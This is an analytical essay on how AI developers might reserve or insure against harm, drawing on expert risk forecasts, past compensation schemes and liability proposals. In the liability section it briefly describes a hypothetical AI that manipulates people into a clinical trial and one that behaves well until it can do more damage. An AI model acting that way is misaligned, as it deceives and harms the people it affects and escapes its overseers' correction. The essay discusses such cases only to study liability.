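No real loss is infinite, and a developer can't pay more than it has. For a developer with $100 billion, an index of 1 gives an average payment of about $12.5 million per loss. Victims bear any loss above $100 billion, so the calculation gives the developer a usable figure only because it leaves out the worst part of the harm. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, lists excessive maximum losses, large average losses and gaps in what insurers know about their customers among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI.

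### What experts forecast

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 53% in each of the four years since ChatGPT came out, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. A developer would therefore have to ask experts to estimate the chance.

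*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the best-known attempt at such an estimate. In 2022, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had made accurate predictions on other subjects, made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their numbers. One question was whether, at some point before 2100, AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Spread evenly over the period, these probabilities are roughly 0.16% and 0.03% a year.

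For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about that risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups could not name any event before 2030 that would close more than a small part of the gap, so a developer could not expect new evidence to settle how large its reserve should be soon. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, also found disagreement. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least 10%.

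For setting reserves, forecasts of disasters that a company and a court system would survive are more useful than forecasts of extinction, after which nobody would collect. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% with strong safeguards on the models and checks on synthetic DNA orders. At $5 million a death, 100,000 deaths would be a loss of $500 billion.

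All these forecasts predate the models of 2026, and experts might answer differently now. Mengesha and colleagues accept expert opinion when no data exist, but they advise analysts to give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The forecasts of the superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament fall within that limit, but those of the two 2024 groups do not.

Insurers can also estimate losses from events that have no history by describing one event in detail and adding up the damage. The US government has for years required insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that it require the same for the most severe AI risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, has published a scenario with about $100 billion in direct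 losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that this is a risk scenario and not a forecast. A scenario can show whether a developer could pay for the damage, but calculating an expected loss also requires a probability, which the developer still has to get from experts.

### A worked reserve

A hypothetical developer has a chatbot with 200 million users and wants to hold reserves against next year's harm, as an expected-loss rule would require. It starts with ordinary injuries, such as those from wrong medical advice. From its records, it estimates one serious injury a year for every 10 million users, and its lawyers expect 20% of the injured people to receive compensation averaging $5 million each.

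200 million ÷ 10 million = 20 injuries

20 × 20% × $5 million = $20 million

If the injuries are independent of each other, the actual cost will fall between $5 million and $40 million in about 19 years out of 20. A company of this size could easily absorb the difference.

The developer then includes in its estimate a catastrophe that would cost it $100 billion. Its specialists put the yearly chance between 0.1% and 1%. This tenfold range is much narrower than the 170-fold gap between the two groups in the 2024 study.

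0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

The total reserve is therefore between $120 million and $1.02 billion. The table shows how much each assumption matters.

| Assumptions | Ordinary harm | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe | $20 million | $100 million | $120 million |
| Injuries twice as common | $40 million | $100 million | $140 million |
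| Half of the injured people compensated | $50 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| Average payment of $10 million | $40 million | $100 million | $140 million |
| All three of these changes together | $200 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| As in the first row, but with a 1% chance of catastrophe | $20 million | $1 billion | $1.02 billion |

If the developer has underestimated ordinary harm by a factor of ten, the total expected loss rises by $180 million. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% adds $900 million. An auditor could check the injury records and settlements, but the total would still depend on the chance of catastrophe, which no record can confirm.

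A reserve against a single unlikely event would do little for the victims, because it equals the event's probability times its cost. If a $100 billion loss has a 1% chance of happening, the developer reserves $1 billion, which would cover 1% of the loss even if the developer held it all in cash. If the chance is 0.1%, the reserve would cover 0.1%.

A developer could pay the same amount into a ring-fenced fund every year in which no catastrophe happens. Without interest, a fund that received $1 billion a year would take 100 years to reach $100 billion. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, there is a 63% chance that one would happen before the fund was full.

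## How other industries set money aside for harm

If a developer saves for a catastrophe, one may well happen before the fund is full. Other industries have dealt with this problem for decades, because US law makes nuclear plant owners, coal companies and vaccine buyers pay towards some kinds of harm before anyone makes a claim. Some of these arrangements have paid everyone they were meant to pay, while others have paid victims five cents for each dollar owed.

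### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers harm to the public from an accident at a US nuclear plant, including injuries, damaged property and evacuees' living costs. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, so it capped what they could owe. Because ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, the act is the main source of compensation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts.

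| Source of money | Amount | When reactor owners pay |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | $500 million | Every year, through premiums |
| Charge on all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million each, or $15 billion | After an accident that costs more than the insurance |
| Surcharge on the same reactors | Up to about $7.9 million each, or $750 million | If a court finds that the other two may not be enough |

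If damages exceed this total of about $16 billion, Congress has to decide whether to provide more. The site insurance is the most that private insurers will sell, and Congress wrote the charge into law, so neither sum required an estimate of the chance of a meltdown. The insurers need such an estimate to set their premium, which averages about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. They presumably expect to pay out less than the premium in an average year.

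A pool of insurance companies covers the $500 million, but nobody holds the $15 billion in reserve. The federal rule on eCFR calls it a "deferred premium", which reactor owners pay only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the charge cannot exceed $24.7 million per reactor in any year, or about $2.3 billion from all of them. At that rate, collecting the full amount would take more than six years, and some victims might have to wait that long.

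The largest test of US nuclear accident insurance so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, the last of it in 2003. They first advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. No US accident has led to public claims above the site's own insurance, so the charge on other reactors, which would cover the excess, remains untested. That charge would fall far short of the compensation for a disaster like the one at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, which has passed 10 trillion yen, or more than $60 billion.

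Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018), while supporters reply that victims might get less money, or wait longer for it, through ordinary lawsuits. Both can be right, depending on the size of the accident. The act offers quick and certain payment for a $1 billion accident, but it would leave about $84 billion of the damage from a $100 billion accident to Congress or the victims.

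### Does the nuclear model fit AI?

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) makes the best-known case for copying this system. It proposes a special liability rule for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the model's developer would be liable, whether or not it was careless. The law would cap that liability and require the developer to insure against it.

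Trout defends the cap by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A cap well above that level, backed by compulsory insurance, would get victims more money than unlimited liability would. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. He thinks compulsory insurance also helps because the developers that move fastest are probably those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay for it now, based on someone else's estimate.

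Trout expects the greatest benefit to come from the work insurers would do to prevent accidents. Nuclear insurers have too few past accidents to set prices from, so they send engineers to inspect the plants. Because they work as a pool, no competitor can take advantage of research another insurer paid for. The plant owners also inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took those warnings to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

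The comparison is weak on funding. Trout's cap has to be higher than developers can pay, yet low enough for insurers to cover. Anthropic alone has $131 billion in cash, but Trout later estimated that one company can buy about $20 billion of insurance. Nuclear power had the same gap in 1957, when private insurers offered $60 million per plant and the federal government added $500 million. The charge on all reactors began to replace the government's share only in 1975, when there were enough reactors to spread it over. Trout likewise leaves uninsurable risks to the government.

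AI has too few large developers for such a charge to work in the same way. If six of them shared a $15 billion charge, each would owe $2.5 billion, which the richest could easily pay. If a $500 billion catastrophe bankrupted the developer responsible, the other five would each owe $100 billion, just as customers might be abandoning their models too. Reactor owners could also lose revenue when they owed the charge. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors, including those of companies not involved in the accident.

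Inspection might carry over to AI better, though it would be harder to do. Reactors run for decades, so what engineers learn about them stays useful, but AI developers replace their leading models every few months. American utilities mostly had local monopolies when they set up their institute, so they lost little by telling each other about their mistakes, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. It is also obvious which reactor has melted down, but if criminals use a model with published weights, investigators may never find out whose it was. Making the developer solely liable would then leave the victims with nobody to sue. It is also unclear how much of the nuclear industry's safety record is due to insurers, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants.

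### Dismantling nuclear plants

The owner of a nuclear plant must eventually take it apart and remove the radioactive material, even if nothing goes wrong, so accountants treat this cost differently from the cost of an accident. The owner records the expected cost as a liability from the time the plant starts running, because running it creates the duty to clean it up. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires financial backing beyond this accounting entry, which for most plants is a trust fund separate from the owner's other assets.

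The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a minimum amount of decommissioning funding for each type of reactor and requires owners to adjust it every year for changes in the cost of labour, energy and waste burial. An owner may instead use an estimate for its own plant if it is at least as high. Owners report on their funds every two years, or every year once a plant is close to shutting down, and must make up any shortfall by the next report.

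Nuclear decommissioning funds held about $84 billion for the 94 operating reactors at the end of 2024, and the NRC found no shortfalls, according to *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Reports* (Kock, 2026). Another $11.5 billion was available for 23 reactors that owners were already dismantling. All of those owners showed that they could finish the work, some by adding other guarantees.

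Part of this success came from the stock market. Callan (2025), an investment consultant, found that the funds covered 82.5% of estimated costs in 2022 and almost 100% in 2024, after US share prices had risen 58%. A fund for AI harm would have to invest differently. AI companies now make up a large part of the stock market, so a serious AI accident could shrink the fund just as victims made their claims.

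The estimates are often too low even when the task is known. The NRC's inspector general had the accounting firm Crowe review the agency's supervision of the funds (Nuehring, 2025). The firm compared planned and actual spending in 62 annual reports and found that owners had spent more than planned in 49. In 38 of those cases, the owners gave a reasonable explanation, such as doing work earlier than scheduled.

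The review also describes four plants where the owner had spent trust money, only $266,000 in total, on things unrelated to dismantling. NRC inspectors found all four cases during routine visits. The staff who check the funds' finances look mainly at whether there is enough money, and seldom at how owners spend it. A ring-fenced fund for AI harm would need someone to check both its size and its spending.

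### Coal mines

US coal companies must restore the land they mine by refilling pits, replanting and keeping the water clean. Since 1977, federal law has required a company to provide a financial guarantee before it starts digging. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a study by Congress's auditors, describes how regulators set the amount. The regulator, usually a state agency, estimates what it would have to spend to restore the land if the company did not. It reviews the figure regularly, and one Wyoming mine's guarantee fell by almost $35 million when fuel became cheaper.

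In 2017 regulators held guarantees worth about $10.2 billion, in three forms.

| Type | Who pays if the company does not | Amount in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | A separate company, which charges the mine a fee | $7.8 billion |
| Collateral | The regulator uses cash, securities or property that the mine has pledged | $1.2 billion |
| Self-bond | Nobody else, since the mine has only promised to pay | $1.2 billion |

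A self-bond closely resembles an accounting reserve, because the company acknowledges the cost but keeps the money. To qualify, a company had to show it was financially sound, for example with a high credit rating or a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth. When federal officials approved the rules in 1983, they thought such companies were unlikely to go bankrupt.

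Three of the largest U.S. coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, filed for bankruptcy within ten months. They had self-bonded, meaning they had promised to pay for mine cleanup without posting collateral. Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016) puts their self-bonds at roughly $3.6 billion, based on securities filings, while GAO gives about $2 billion, from a federal policy notice. Whichever figure is right, the guarantees had lost most of their value just when regulators might need them.

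Regulators had trouble predicting which coal companies would fail. The companies' financial reports described the past, and a subsidiary could qualify to self-bond, or guarantee restoration with its own promise to pay, even though its parent company was in trouble. A state might not know how much the same company had promised to other states. Once a company was failing, the regulator had little power over it. In 2015 Wyoming ordered one operator to replace a $411 million self-bond. The operator went bankrupt without doing so, and the state let it keep mining with no valid guarantee because the operator needed income from coal to restore the land. The state settled for a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of the restoration cost, in case the operator closed for good.

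The operator replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order. By late 2017 all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. Taxpayers did not have to pay, largely because the companies survived bankruptcy. Savage (2022), who urged Congress to ban self-bonds, testified that later bankruptcies were already causing serious problems in some states. GAO had also recommended a ban. Another federal agency had stopped accepting self-bonds for metal mines in 2001, after bankruptcies in that industry.

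Guarantees backed by other people's money do not always cover the full cost either. Between 2007 and 2016, mine operators forfeited more than 450 guarantees of all kinds. The money was enough in 52% of cases and too little in 22%, and the regulator did not yet know about the rest. One reason for the shortfalls is that guarantees include nothing for long-term water pollution, because the law forbids regulators to approve a mine that they expect to cause it. When such pollution appears anyway, the company may no longer be able to pay.

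AI developers could also leave disasters out of their estimates if they based those estimates on their own release decisions, because a company would presumably not release a model it thought likely to cause a disaster.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is an example of harm that had already occurred but whose size nobody could tell. American industry used this fireproof mineral widely, most of all in the early 1970s, and it causes lung disease and cancer 10 to 45 years after a person breathes it in. The result was a vast amount of what insurers call "incurred but not reported" harm, and they reserved for it under existing accounting rules.

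Insurers' estimates of their asbestos losses kept rising. In 2012, AM Best, which rates insurance companies, raised its estimate of the US industry's total asbestos losses by $10 billion to $85 billion (Claims Journal, *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B*, 2012). In 2016 it added another $15 billion (Insurance Journal, 2016). Patients were living longer with better treatment, and lawyers kept changing their approach. The estimate has since stayed at $100 billion, and insurers have now funded 97% of their combined asbestos and pollution losses, according to AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*.

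New asbestos losses rose by nearly 29% in 2024, to $1.27 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). Insurers still held $12.37 billion in reserves, enough for about eight years of payments at the current rate. Insurers as a group could survive such large errors in their reserves because claims arrived over decades and the insurers had capital and other business to draw on.

About 100 companies with asbestos liabilities have gone bankrupt. US bankruptcy law lets such a company transfer its asbestos claims to a trust, along with money or shares to pay them, and stay in business. The trust pays people who are ill now and must keep enough for those who will fall ill later. GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011) counted 60 trusts, which had paid about $17.5 billion by the end of 2010. Most could not afford to pay claims in full, and the median trust paid 25% of a claim's value.

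The trust for Johns Manville, by far the largest American asbestos producer, did much worse. The company went bankrupt in 1982, and the trust opened in November 1988 with about $2 billion. Experts had told the bankruptcy court to expect between 83,000 and 100,000 claims by 2049, but the trust received more than 132,000 by the end of 1989. It soon ran out of cash for new claims, and a judge ordered an overhaul, as the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement in Manville Trust Case* (1990) reported.

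Later forecasts were not much better. In *Testimony of Mr. David T. Austern* (2002), Austern, then the trust's general counsel, lists how many claims its experts expected between 2002 and 2049.

| Year of forecast | Claims expected from 2002 to 2049 |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 48,600 |
| 1995 | 266,000 |
| 1997 | 333,500 |
| 2000 | 441,000 |
| 2001 | 1,422,000 |

The experts had decades of medical research and, by 2001, more than half a million claims. They wrongly assumed that people would fall ill, see a doctor and then find a lawyer, so the number of claims would follow the number of illnesses. Austern told Congress there was evidence that claims did not arise this way. A developer that forecasts claims from its error rate would make a similar assumption.

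The trust paid 10% of each claim's value until 2000 and then cut this to 5%, according to Lederer (2005). After the cut, a worker with a $100,000 claim received $5,000. The money was ring-fenced, but the company had put it there only after its bankruptcy, when far too little was left.

### Vaccines

Vaccines occasionally injure the people who receive them. In the 1980s, lawsuits over these injuries drove several manufacturers out of the American market, and Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation programme. People who believe a covered vaccine has harmed them must apply to the programme before suing, but they do not have to prove anyone was careless. In return, the law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits.

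The money comes from a tax on each vaccine dose of $0.75 for every disease it prevents, according to slides from HRSA (2025), the federal agency that runs the programme. The tax is $0.75 on a flu vaccine and $2.25 on a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The money goes into a trust fund in the US Treasury, where the manufacturers can't use it. Claims can be paid only from this fund, and if it ran short, people would be paid in the order in which their cases were decided, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §9510*, a copy of the law with a summary.

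By August 2026 the programme had paid about $5.6 billion since 1988, according to HRSA (2026). It had found 13,310 claims eligible and dismissed 13,360. The average cost per eligible claim was about $420,000, including lawyers' fees. Between 2006 and 2024, the programme compensated about two people per million doses (11,050 people and over 5 billion doses). These figures imply a rough cost of a little over 90 cents a dose, which is in the same range as the tax.

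This calculation is possible because the programme counts doses, the harm usually appears soon after the injection, and officials keep a list of recognised injuries for each vaccine. The law also limits some of the cost by capping compensation at $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. Congress set those caps in 1986 and has not raised them for inflation, so the programme is stable partly because the people it compensates receive less in real terms. A bill from July 2026 would raise the tax to $2.20 for many vaccines and extend the list to others, including those for COVID-19, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9672* (2026).

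A charge on AI subscriptions, similar to the vaccine tax, could pay for common, recognisable injuries without a lawsuit over each one. But the vaccine tax is the same for safe and risky products, so it gives manufacturers no reason to make their products safer. Congress could accept this because regulators test each vaccine before anyone can sell it. An AI fund would need either a safety regulator or a charge that rose with each developer's record of harm.

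### Hurricanes that have not happened yet

The most ambitious kind of AI reserve would cover a catastrophe that may never happen. Insurers have long wanted to hold similar reserves for hurricanes and earthquakes, but accounting rules forbid it.

An insurer that covers coastal homes with one-year policies might face a 2% chance each year of a hurricane that would cost it $1 billion, so it includes $20 million for this in each year's premiums. In a year without a hurricane, the $20 million becomes profit. The insurer would rather put it in a reserve, which would reach $500 million after 25 years without a hurricane. But it may hold reserves only for losses from storms that have already struck, including claims not yet filed, and for the unused part of premiums on policies still in force.

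In 1975 FASB, which sets US accounting standards, barred insurers from reserving for catastrophes that had not yet happened, in the same standard that stopped uninsured companies from reserving for future fires. A hurricane with a 2% chance of striking each year has about a 64% chance of striking at least once in 50 years, but nobody can say whether it will strike in the few months left on today's policies. A storm ten years from now will damage homes under policies that nobody has bought yet, and the insurer may have stopped covering the coast by then, so it owes nothing for that storm at the end of this year. The IASB, which sets international standards, wrote a similar ban into its first insurance standard in 2004, and the standard that replaced it in 2023 also keeps future policies out of an insurer's liabilities.

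The IASB also objected that such reserves would smooth profits, as hidden reserves at banks can, and so keep investors from seeing how volatile the business is. The board accepted that insurers should set money aside for disasters, but as a separately labelled part of their capital, where it would not affect profit.

Opponents of the ban argue that it makes years without a hurricane look too profitable. Customers paid the $20 million to cover hurricanes, so counting it all as profit in such a year resembles the old bank rule, under which lenders counted the extra interest on risky loans but not the defaults. The insurer also pays tax on the profit, and shareholders may expect a dividend from it, so the money may be gone when a hurricane comes. Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about $15 billion in Florida and Louisiana in 1992 and bankrupted around ten of them. Germany and some other countries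 let insurers build reserves against bad years in their domestic accounts. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed tax-free disaster reserves several times since the late 1990s, without success.

I think the ban is right for accounts that investors use, and the example supports it. There is an 18% chance that the hurricane comes within the first ten years, when the reserve would hold at most $200 million. The insurer would need at least $800 million more, which insurers get from capital and from reinsurance (insurance they buy from other insurers). A reinsurer can cover Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes with the same money because the two are unlikely to happen in the same year. US supervisors also require insurers to hold capital against a once-in-a-century hurricane or earthquake loss.

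An AI developer has a weaker case for a catastrophe reserve than the insurer does. The insurer can draw on more than a century of storm records and has collected a premium for the risk, while the developer has no comparable records and has collected no such premium. But the ban on catastrophe reserves does less damage in insurance, because supervisors make insurers hold capital and nobody requires that of AI developers. I expect accountants would refuse to let developers reserve for a catastrophe, which would leave the people at risk with neither a reserve nor required capital to protect them.

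State regulators work around the ban for American mortgage insurers, which pay lenders when home buyers default. They require the insurers to put half of their premiums into a contingency reserve and generally keep the money there for ten years. The reserve appears in the accounts the insurers file with regulators but does not reduce the profit they report to investors. The reserves still fell short after 2008, when house prices collapsed across the country. Several insurers stopped selling policies, and some at first paid only 50 or 60 cents in cash per dollar of claims.

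### Why some arrangements worked

Three conditions explain most of these results. It helps if the company is certain to owe something, if somebody can measure how much, and if the money is out of the company's reach.

| Arrangement | Certain to owe? | Measurable? | Out of the company's reach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear dismantling trusts | Yes | Roughly | Yes | No shortfalls in the latest review |
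| Vaccine fund | Yes, across all doses | Yes | Yes | Has paid $5.6 billion |
| Coal surety bonds and collateral | Yes | Mostly, except for water pollution | Yes | Some guarantees too small |
| Coal self-bonds | Yes | Mostly, except for water pollution | No | Billions at risk in three bankruptcies |
| Manville asbestos trust | Yes | No | Yes, after the bankruptcy | Paid 5% of claims |
| Nuclear accident scheme | No | No | Only the site insurance | Covered Three Mile Island, otherwise untested |

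The two kinds of coal guarantee cover the same work at similar mines, so the difference in risk comes from who holds the money. An AI reserve that exists only in the developer's accounts has the same weakness as a self-bond. The Manville trust and the dismantling trusts both kept money out of the company's reach, but the Manville trustees had to guess how many people would sue, while the dismantling trusts pay to take apart buildings whose size and contents engineers know. How well a separate fund protects victims therefore also depends on how accurately someone can estimate the harm.

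The nuclear accident scheme does not fully meet any of the conditions. Congress addressed this by capping owners' liability, which gave them a fixed amount to plan for and left the public to bear the rest. A similar cap would make losses from AI catastrophes easier to fund, but the public would again bear any losses above it.

The timing of collection also mattered. Plant owners set aside money for dismantling their reactors while they were still selling electricity from them, and the vaccine fund collects its tax when a vaccine is sold. The Manville trust received its money only after the company had gone bankrupt, and Wyoming demanded a replacement guarantee only when the operator no longer qualified for a self-bond. Collecting from AI developers is easiest while their revenue is growing quickly and investors are eager to buy their shares, but that is also when the least is known about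 the harm.

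## Proposals for AI liability and insurance, and where a reserve would fit

A developer has to cover only the harm for which it is legally liable. Most proposals for AI liability would make it liable for more, while proposals for AI insurance concern who holds the money and who checks the developer's work. None of the best-known proposals would have developers record a reserve for expected losses in their accounts, but each would change how large that reserve should be.

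### Strict liability

US courts judge most accidents by the negligence rule, so an injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In the 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that this test is too narrow for AI. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer ran the standard tests on a model, but probably not whether the developer should have released a model that nobody fully understands. If a criminal then got around the safeguards and used the model for a huge scam, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were weak.

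Weil, a law professor, wants courts to apply strict liability instead, as they do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. A developer would then pay for foreseeable harm even if it had been careful. If people lose $200 million and the developer owes 25% of that under negligence law, it needs a $50 million reserve. If strict liability raised its share to 60%, it would need $120 million. The estimate might become easier because lawyers would no longer have to predict whether a jury would find the developer careless, though they would still have to predict how many victims could prove that the model caused their injury.

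Critics say strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it would do so only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow down. This argument depends on developers and their customers receiving most of the benefits. A model that speeds up medical research may help millions of people who never pay the developer, but strict liability would make the developer pay for all the harm the model causes.

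### Damages for near misses

Weil accepts that strict liability does little about a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, meaning small accidents that could easily have been disasters. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a drug company. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates some into taking part, and a few of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. A more capable system with the same fault might have behaved well until it could do much more damage. The court would make the responsible company pay for both the injuries and the risk it took of the larger disaster.

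To make a company bear the whole risk, the award would have to be

punitive damages per near miss = harm from the catastrophe ÷ near misses expected per catastrophe

If there were 1,000 near misses for every $500 billion catastrophe, each near miss would cost the developer $500 million. If there were only ten, each would cost $50 billion, which is more than a single company can insure and more than most developers have. Weil uses these two ratios to show where the method works and where it fails. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new drugs.

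The proposal would also change which liabilities developers record. Accounting rules do not let a developer record a liability for a catastrophe that has not happened, but a near miss is a past event. If the developer would probably lose a lawsuit over the near miss and could estimate the award, it would have to record the award, including punitive damages. Its accounts would then reflect part of the risk of a future catastrophe. The developer would often have to pay the punitive damages itself, because California, New York and some other states do not let insurers cover them.

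Courts might refuse to award such sums. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, although judges may also consider the harm a defendant could have caused. Suppose a court awarded $1 million in compensation to one of the companies whose systems were entered by AI models in the summer of 2026. Punitive damages of $500 million would be 500 times that amount, and the judge would have to base them on the chance of a catastrophe, for which some experts' estimates differ more than a hundredfold.

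*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, a University of Oxford paper, recommends a similar package of strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and wider punitive damages for catastrophes that insurers cannot cover.

### Would compulsory insurance make developers more careful?

Shavell found that compulsory insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer cannot see the company's precautions. Economists call this moral hazard.

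Trout asks when an insurer's influence on a company outweighs the moral hazard that insurance creates. He looks at why companies take too little care without insurance and when an insurer could correct this. He finds that insurers have the most potential to help with catastrophes that hurt third parties, because customers do not punish a company for these risks in advance and overconfident founders tend to ignore them. By contrast, customers already push companies to be careful about ordinary product faults.

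Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), that would cover a few large developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He does not expect this to happen unless a law requires it. He thinks the law should also bar "pure captives", which insure only their parent company, so a captive of the kind OpenAI considered would not satisfy it. A captive sets money aside but gives no outsider a reason to inspect the developer.

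*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), develops the idea. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have its members review each other's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. The article argues that lawsuits cannot do this, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, not in expert investigations. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the AI insurance company where Trout works, so all three have a stake in the market they want to enlarge.

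*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) makes the opposing case, arguing that cyber insurers spent more than two decades trying to reduce the risk of computer attacks and largely failed. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers did not know how often they happened or what they cost. Early policies mostly covered stolen personal data, because state laws required companies to disclose those thefts. When ransomware attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

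Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and feared that closer inspection would send customers to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and a customer that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers could not learn much from their own claims either, because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept the findings out of the records in case a plaintiff obtained them.

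Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with chatbots and AI agents, though not with self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide. They prefer laws that require developers to report risks and incidents, which would give insurers the kind of data they lacked for cyberattacks. The Institute for Law & AI published their article without endorsing it, and in another post published the opposing argument that insurers have a commercial reason to reduce harm, because safer customers make fewer claims and lower premiums attract more customers. The post's example is car insurers, which offer safety training and track how people drive.

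The evidence from cyber insurance is strongest against a law that only requires every AI company to buy some insurance, which Trout also considers the worse option. A single mutual insurer would have no competitors to lose customers to, and it could afford to send engineers to its handful of members. But it would still have few past losses to base premiums on, and its owners would be the companies it was supposed to discipline.

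In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Allen (2026) proposes four government measures to build a healthy market for AI insurance. His aim, unlike Trout's, is to speed up the use of AI through insurance, since a business may not use an agent that no insurer will cover. Trout and Allen could both support a larger market, but if insurers covered many more businesses and AI caused the same harm per use, only Allen's aim would be met.

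### No-fault compensation

A no-fault fund pays injured people whether or not anyone was careless, as the American vaccine injury programme does. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots and a similar fund for damage that no policy covered. Trout also finds that insurance would work best with no-fault liability, or with a rule that makes one party alone liable. An insurer could then price the harm without guessing whom a court would blame.

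Someone would still have to decide which injuries the AI caused. A business can usually show from an agent's logs that the agent deleted its files. A person who became depressed during months of talking to a chatbot may have done so for other reasons, and officials could not determine the cause from a list of recognised injuries. A fund of this kind therefore suits lost data and wrong payments better than much of the harm alleged in the current lawsuits against OpenAI.

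### Anthropic's position and the state laws

Anthropic has moved towards accepting more liability. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers about the bill SB 1047, which Weil quotes, the company accepted that a developer should share liability for an actual catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the harm. Weil objected that best practice may not be good enough when nobody has solved the technical problem, and that after the worst catastrophes there may be no court left to award damages.

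In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) argues that complying with a future federal safety law should not give a developer immunity from lawsuits under state law (a "safe harbor"), or even a presumption that it was not liable. It also argues that federal law should preserve people's existing rights to sue under state law. By contrast, participants in a RAND discussion included safe harbors among six tools for governing AI. Under a safe harbor, a developer that followed the rules could largely stop reserving for the harm they cover, which it could not do under Anthropic's position.

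The framework subjects developers to testing, independent evaluation and fines that grow with revenue, but it doesn't require insurance or a reserve. In November, Anthropic's chief executive named five principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of progress. Liability is not one of the five, although *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) suggests that the company's position on liability may matter most to insurers.

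It is less clear what compromise Anthropic would accept. A draft federal bill that it had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in October. The head of its federal affairs team said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a draft need not contain everything a company wants, but concluded that Anthropic seems willing to settle for a compromise he finds unacceptable.

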